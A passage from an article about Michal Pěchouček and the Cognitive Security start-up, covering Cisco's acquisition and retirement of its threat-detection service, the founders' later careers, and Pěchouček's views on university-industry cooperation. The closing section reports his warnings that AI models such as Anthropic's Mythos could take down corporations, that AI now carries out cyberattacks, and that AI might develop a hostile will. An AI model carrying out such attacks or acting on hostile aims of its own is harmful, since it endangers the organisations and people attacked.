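However, the labels came from CTA. A computer counted as infected if CTA had identified malware as the cause of at least one of its requests in a five-minute period. Pevný and Somol admitted that many of the "clean" computers were probably infected. Their results therefore show how well the neural network could reproduce CTA's verdicts from much cruder labels, but give little information about how many infections both systems missed. They called the precision very high but published it only as curves, with no single detection rate to compare with the 67% of Bartos and colleagues. Some versions of the network also did much worse on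 the test data than on the training data. Pevný and Somol suspected that these versions had memorised patterns of particular malware and become, in effect, complicated signature detectors.

### The end of the product

Cisco renamed CTA twice. By June 2019 it was calling the Prague team and its technology Cognitive Intelligence. It still used that name in December 2020, when it announced that the technology no longer worked with Cloud Web Security, the service it had launched with, because Cisco had retired that service. The final name was Global Threat Alerts, which Cisco's *What are you missing when you don't enable global threat alerts* identifies as the former CTA.

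Cisco shut the service down on 31 July 2024 and pointed customers to Cisco XDR, a newer cloud product for detecting threats (Cisco, 2024). It told them XDR was the closest match but not a one-to-one replacement. Cisco gave no reason for the closure in either notice and did not say whether XDR uses any of the Prague algorithms.

What happened to the centre later is less clear. In 2019, Cisco had offices on Charles Square in Prague, close to CTU's electrical engineering faculty. An undated Cisco job advertisement, *Research Engineer*, offers work in Prague on detecting malware with machine learning and large language models, in collaboration with academic partners. This suggests that Cisco continued similar research there, but a copy of an advertisement on a job site is not enough to establish the team's size or whether it still exists.

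### Where the founders went

While Pěchouček directed Cisco's centre, he was also a venture partner at Credo Ventures, a Czech investment fund, and in 2015 he co-founded Blindspot Solutions, which developed AI for industry. He headed CTU's computer science department from 2016 to 2019 and stood unsuccessfully for rector in 2017.

In September 2019 Pěchouček became chief technology officer of Avast, the Czech antivirus company. He kept his professorship at the Czech Technical University and continued to run its Artificial Intelligence Center. Three other AI scientists joined Avast with him and reserved one day a week for teaching and supervising doctoral students at the university. From 2022 to 2024 he was chief technology officer of Gen Digital, the American company formerly called NortonLifeLock.

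Řehák later started another Czech company, Resistant AI. Pěchouček has been an investor in it since 2019 and lists its earlier name as Bulletproof.AI, so the two founders of Cognitive Security still had a business connection six years after selling it. There is no comparable public record for most of the 28 people who joined Cisco in 2013.

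## How Pěchouček explains the move from research to product

Pěchouček gave his fullest public account of Cognitive Security in September 2021, when he was chief technology officer of Avast. He said in a Modern CTO podcast interview, *Michal Pěchouček, CTO of Avast*, that academics work for citations and publications. He also liked other scientists to read his papers, but he cared more about what his work did for people and businesses, so he had founded companies with his doctoral students and fellow researchers.

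In an interview with Rob Scammell for the technology site Verdict during the pandemic, he also mentioned founding companies with former doctoral students. In his inaugural speech as rector in March 2026, he recalled a dream he had shared with some of those students, that research benefits society most when someone can commercialise the results, for example through a start-up.

In his 2021 account, Pěchouček dated the company to 2008, while his curriculum vitae gives 2009. He also recalled that nobody at the time believed AI could work in cybersecurity. That can't have been true of researchers, because CAMNEP built on published detection methods. Customers were probably harder to convince. Pavel Minařík, who worked on CAMNEP and later became chief technology officer of Flowmon, said in an interview on Flowmon's website that the company's own behaviour-based product took a long time to establish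 itself. He said trials won customers over by finding malware on their own networks.

Pěchouček said that Cognitive Security had a great product and a good customer base, but gave no figures. According to CTU's summary (2026) of a video interview he gave E15 in May 2026, he sold the start-up to Cisco for hundreds of millions of crowns, which is the nearest thing to a published price. That would be somewhere between $10 million and $50 million at the exchange rate of early 2013, far below what Cisco offered for Intucell the same month. CTU cites no source for the figure, so it is only a rough guide.

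### Image processing or trust models

On the podcast, Pěchouček traced the company's technology to an idea he shared with his colleagues, that they could process network traffic much as AI researchers process images. They used "ensemble-based" machine learning, which combines several models, to find anomalies in the traffic that led them to advanced persistent threats. On Avast's blog, Lamb-Hall (2021), in *Meet the “Modern CTO” Michal Pechoucek*, presented the analogy as a personal realisation and a key moment in his career, although Pěchouček had said "we" and claimed only a similarity.

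He had described the choice differently to Scammell. He said that while his fellow scientists were applying AI to images, he chose cybersecurity because it was one of the most complex fields available.

Neither version matches what he and his co-authors wrote in 2008. They presented CAMNEP as an application of trust modelling, which came from multi-agent research. Papers from the time are better evidence of an idea's origin than an interview 13 years later. By 2021 image recognition was also one of the best-known successes of AI, which made it a convenient comparison for a general audience.

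The two stories overlap in two ways. CAMNEP combined several detectors, making it an ensemble in the usual sense, and image recognition systems often combine models too. CAMNEP also smoothed scores over similar flows, much as photo software removes a speckle by averaging it with similar pixels.

Ensembles are common throughout machine learning, and the distinctive part of CAMNEP was its trust models, so these similarities don't show that the team borrowed from image research.

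Pěchouček may also have been attributing later methods to the company's early days. On the same podcast he described Avast's work on deep learning that needs no hand-made features, including "hierarchical multi-instance learning". Pevný and Somol had used a similar approach at Cisco. Such networks learn from fairly raw data, as image recognition networks learn from pixels, so the comparison suits them much better than it suits CAMNEP.

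### Researchers and security specialists

Pěchouček explains more in the podcast about what happens after a company has the algorithms. He described AI researchers and security specialists as two very different communities, and admitted he had struggled at Cisco to get them to respect each other and share what they knew.

Pěchouček found the AI researchers harder to change. They tended to treat the work as a transaction in which the specialists handed over data and got back a trained model. He wanted them to learn from the specialists' years of experience and to see the specialists as customers. The specialists came to accept automation when they saw how fast the number of attacks was growing, provided they kept control of the decisions.

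Pěchouček said that explainability, meaning ways to show why a model produced a given result, brought Avast's specialists and AI researchers together. The specialists wrote their detection rules in YARA, a language for describing patterns in malware, so the researchers made their systems produce YARA rules that the specialists could read. This was a practical compromise, though slightly ironic for a founder of Cognitive Security, because a YARA rule is a kind of signature.

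Pěchouček measured success by how much more a security analyst could achieve in the same time, and spoke of a hundredfold gain. The CAMNEP team had started from the same concern when it called the administrator the bottleneck. His comparison between Cisco and Avast deserves some caution because he was praising his current employer, and he ended the interview by inviting listeners to apply for jobs there.

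### Why companies and universities disappoint each other

As rector, Pěchouček has drawn a general theory from this experience, which he set out in a June 2026 interview with AutoSAP, the Czech car industry's association (*How a cathedral is built according to Michal Pěchouček, Rector of CTU*, 2026). He argued that cooperation between companies and universities fails mainly because they work to different timescales. A company wants its problem solved within three months, or six at most. University researchers work on problems that will matter in five to ten years, and they need a team and doctoral students to do it. Managers who bring a short-term problem to a university often conclude that their own staff would have solved it faster, and he thinks they are right.

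Pěchouček wants companies to ask professors where a technology is going, so that the companies can adjust their plans or even skip a stage of development. He has no plans to make the university work faster. Nobody takes a component to the University of California, Berkeley, for repair, he said, because that would waste the researchers' time.

His main example was Toyota, which has worked with CTU for about 15 years. A team under Jiří Matas, a professor of computer vision, develops machine vision for cars, and Toyota pays the university large sums for this view of the future. Pěchouček also mentioned Adobe, which works with CTU on computer graphics. Few Czech companies see such possibilities, and he blamed CTU for this. He wants to collect the university's most relevant research and market it to them.

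He had made a similar argument to Barbara Häckelová of Vogue in May 2026, adding that a company asking a university only for graduates is not ready to cooperate with it. In November he told Czech Radio (*Matematika je pod brutálním útokem AI*, 2026) that universities' work is about the future, and that they should understand and shape it.

Pěchouček's emphasis changed when he was the one hiring, though a company can want both graduates and research. In 2021 Avast was short of skilled staff, and he was counting on university partnerships, partly because they showed students the company's logo. He said Avast was very successful at recruiting junior staff this way.

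His experience at Avast also complicates the contrast between fast companies and slow universities. He managed about 200 people there. Some fought attackers minute by minute, some built tools over three to 18 months, and some worked on products for three years ahead. He called these different time horizons his biggest challenge as a manager, but he thought the best ideas came from mixing the groups. A large technology company can evidently do some long-term research of its own, as Cisco's Prague centre did when it published new methods while running a live service.

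### Start-ups as the second route

The other way to get research into use, in Pěchouček's view, is for researchers and students to found companies. He told AutoSAP that CTU wanted to establish or support 20 start-ups a year. He gave Vogue the same number when describing a successful CTU in ten years' time, so it seems to be a long-term goal. By late November 2026, Respekt's *Nápad za miliardy?* was reporting that CTU should soon produce ten a year.

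Either number would be a large change. In his election programme, *Vision for CTU for 2026-2030*, Pěchouček called the university's record of founding companies "really poor" and proposed judging the rector partly by the number and economic success of new ones. Brejlová (2026) reported in June, in *ČVUT chce být českým Stanfordem* ("CTU wants to be the Czech Stanford"), that only nine spin-offs had ever come out of CTU. Six of them dated from the previous 12 months, and some of those six from before he took office.

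Pěchouček blames incentives for part of this. When a researcher left to start a company, the dean or head of department lost cheap labour for teaching and writing articles. Jakub Nešetřil, his vice-rector for entrepreneurship and a former start-up founder, added that fewer articles meant a lower chance of winning grants. They now want the university to judge deans and department heads partly by the success of the start-ups their staff create.

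Pěchouček told AutoSAP that CTU can offer the companies legal certainty and an incubator where founders share what they know. CTU will not invest its own money in them, but he expects venture capital to follow. CTU's main program, the TRUE Venture Builder, helps teams that have research but no product to develop one and find their first customers. In November 2026, founders at CTU also got a new space, Vector Space, in Prague's Dejvice district.

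His model is Munich, where UnternehmerTUM, the incubator linked to the Technical University, has 500 employees, produces about 140 start-ups a year and supports 650 in total. Nešetřil calculated that CTU would need 160 employees to match it in proportion to student numbers, but his conservative plan is for about 50. To meet the target of 20 start-ups a year with 50 people, CTU's new and smaller organisation would have to be more productive than the one it copies, with two and a half employees for each new company compared with about three and a half in Munich.

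The Venture Builder could also cost hundreds of millions of crowns, Brejlová reported, over the roughly seven years Nešetřil expects to pass before results are visible. CTU has been looking for outside investors to share the cost. Pěchouček's term lasts four years, and a display on his meeting-room table counts the days. When Mareš (2026) described it in November in *Zakladatelé místo zaměstnanců*, it showed 277 days gone and 1,183 left. If Nešetřil is right, the term will end with the number of companies founded known, but too early to judge most of their economic success.

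Hronová (2026), in *Průša, Kijonková, Vlček a další*, reported that Pěchouček wants to bring Czech universities and business as close together as possible, but that some academics fear business will gain too much influence. He has set up an industrial council to help remove the obstacles to closer cooperation. Its members include Ondřej Vlček, who recruited him to Avast.

### How well Cognitive Security fits the theory

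Pěchouček has used Cognitive Security as evidence that he knows how to turn research into business. In written answers to CTU academics in October 2025, he called it a successful research start-up that had licensed research results from the university. He didn't give the licensing fee.

In the same answers, he ranked licences, and the income from them, as the most important measure of applied research. Research commissioned by companies came a close second. He regarded money from grant agencies mainly as support for producing something a university can license or publish. By that standard, the licence to Cognitive Security was a greater achievement than the American and Czech public funding that had paid for the work.

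The company fits less well with Pěchouček's views on founders. Nešetřil told Brejlová that founders should leave the university completely, with no way back. Pěchouček agreed that successful founders had to stake everything on one venture, and that part-time university work conflicts with this.

Pěchouček himself kept his university post during the Cognitive Security years, oversaw a new degree programme he had co-founded and sat in his faculty's senate. His curriculum vitae also lists three months at the University of Southern California in 2011 as a Fulbright scholar. Řehák, the chief executive, had the main responsibility for the business, but he too still gave CTU as an affiliation on some of his research. Their experience suggests that a scientific founder can stay at the university if someone else runs the business, but it is only one case, and the company might have grown faster if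 both men had left.

The two army contracts for CAMNEP ran for 12 and 19 months, longer than the three to six months that Pěchouček thinks companies will wait but much shorter than his five to ten years. The contracts also required a working system, and people from industry were involved by 2008, so the project doesn't look like long-term research on a distant problem.

Over a longer period, however, the history fits his theory quite well. According to Minařík, CTU and Masaryk University proposed CAMNEP to the army in 2006. The company was founded in 2009 and sold to Cisco in 2013, and Cisco's cloud service followed in 2014. The team was working on something that a large company would want five to ten years later. It could also draw on the multi-agent research that Pěchouček's centre had been doing since 2000. The group built its expertise over many years, although its funding came in short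 instalments with practical goals.

The same people worked at both speeds, and they could begin work on a product without leaving the university. Minařík's team also drew on CAMNEP for a second product, the Anomaly Detection System that Flowmon sold. This supports Pěchouček's case for start-ups, but it also suggests that he dismisses short, practical projects too quickly, since two of them helped create his best-known company.

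### AI and cyberattack

Pěchouček's security background also shapes his warnings about AI. He told AutoSAP in June 2026 that the greatest risks lie in cybersecurity, citing Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that he thinks could put any corporation out of operation. He expects people to do harm with AI before AI develops a hostile will of its own, though he doesn't rule out that happening too. In July he told E15 that AI was now carrying out cyberattacks, as he had long warned it would. In May, however, he had told Goldbergerová (2026), of the magazine Hrot, that the biggest danger was people gradually losing the ability to make their own decisions.

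Pěchouček supports regulation and compares AI to medicines, which people take without knowing how they are made because they trust the approval process. The analogy works best for products such as ChatGPT, where he worries about what a chatbot might say to children. It works less well for cyberattacks, because the attackers who worry him most, such as North Korea, would not submit their models for approval. He has had a different answer for them since at least 2021, when he argued on the podcast that defenders must automate as much as attackers do and save human experts for the attacks that humans design.
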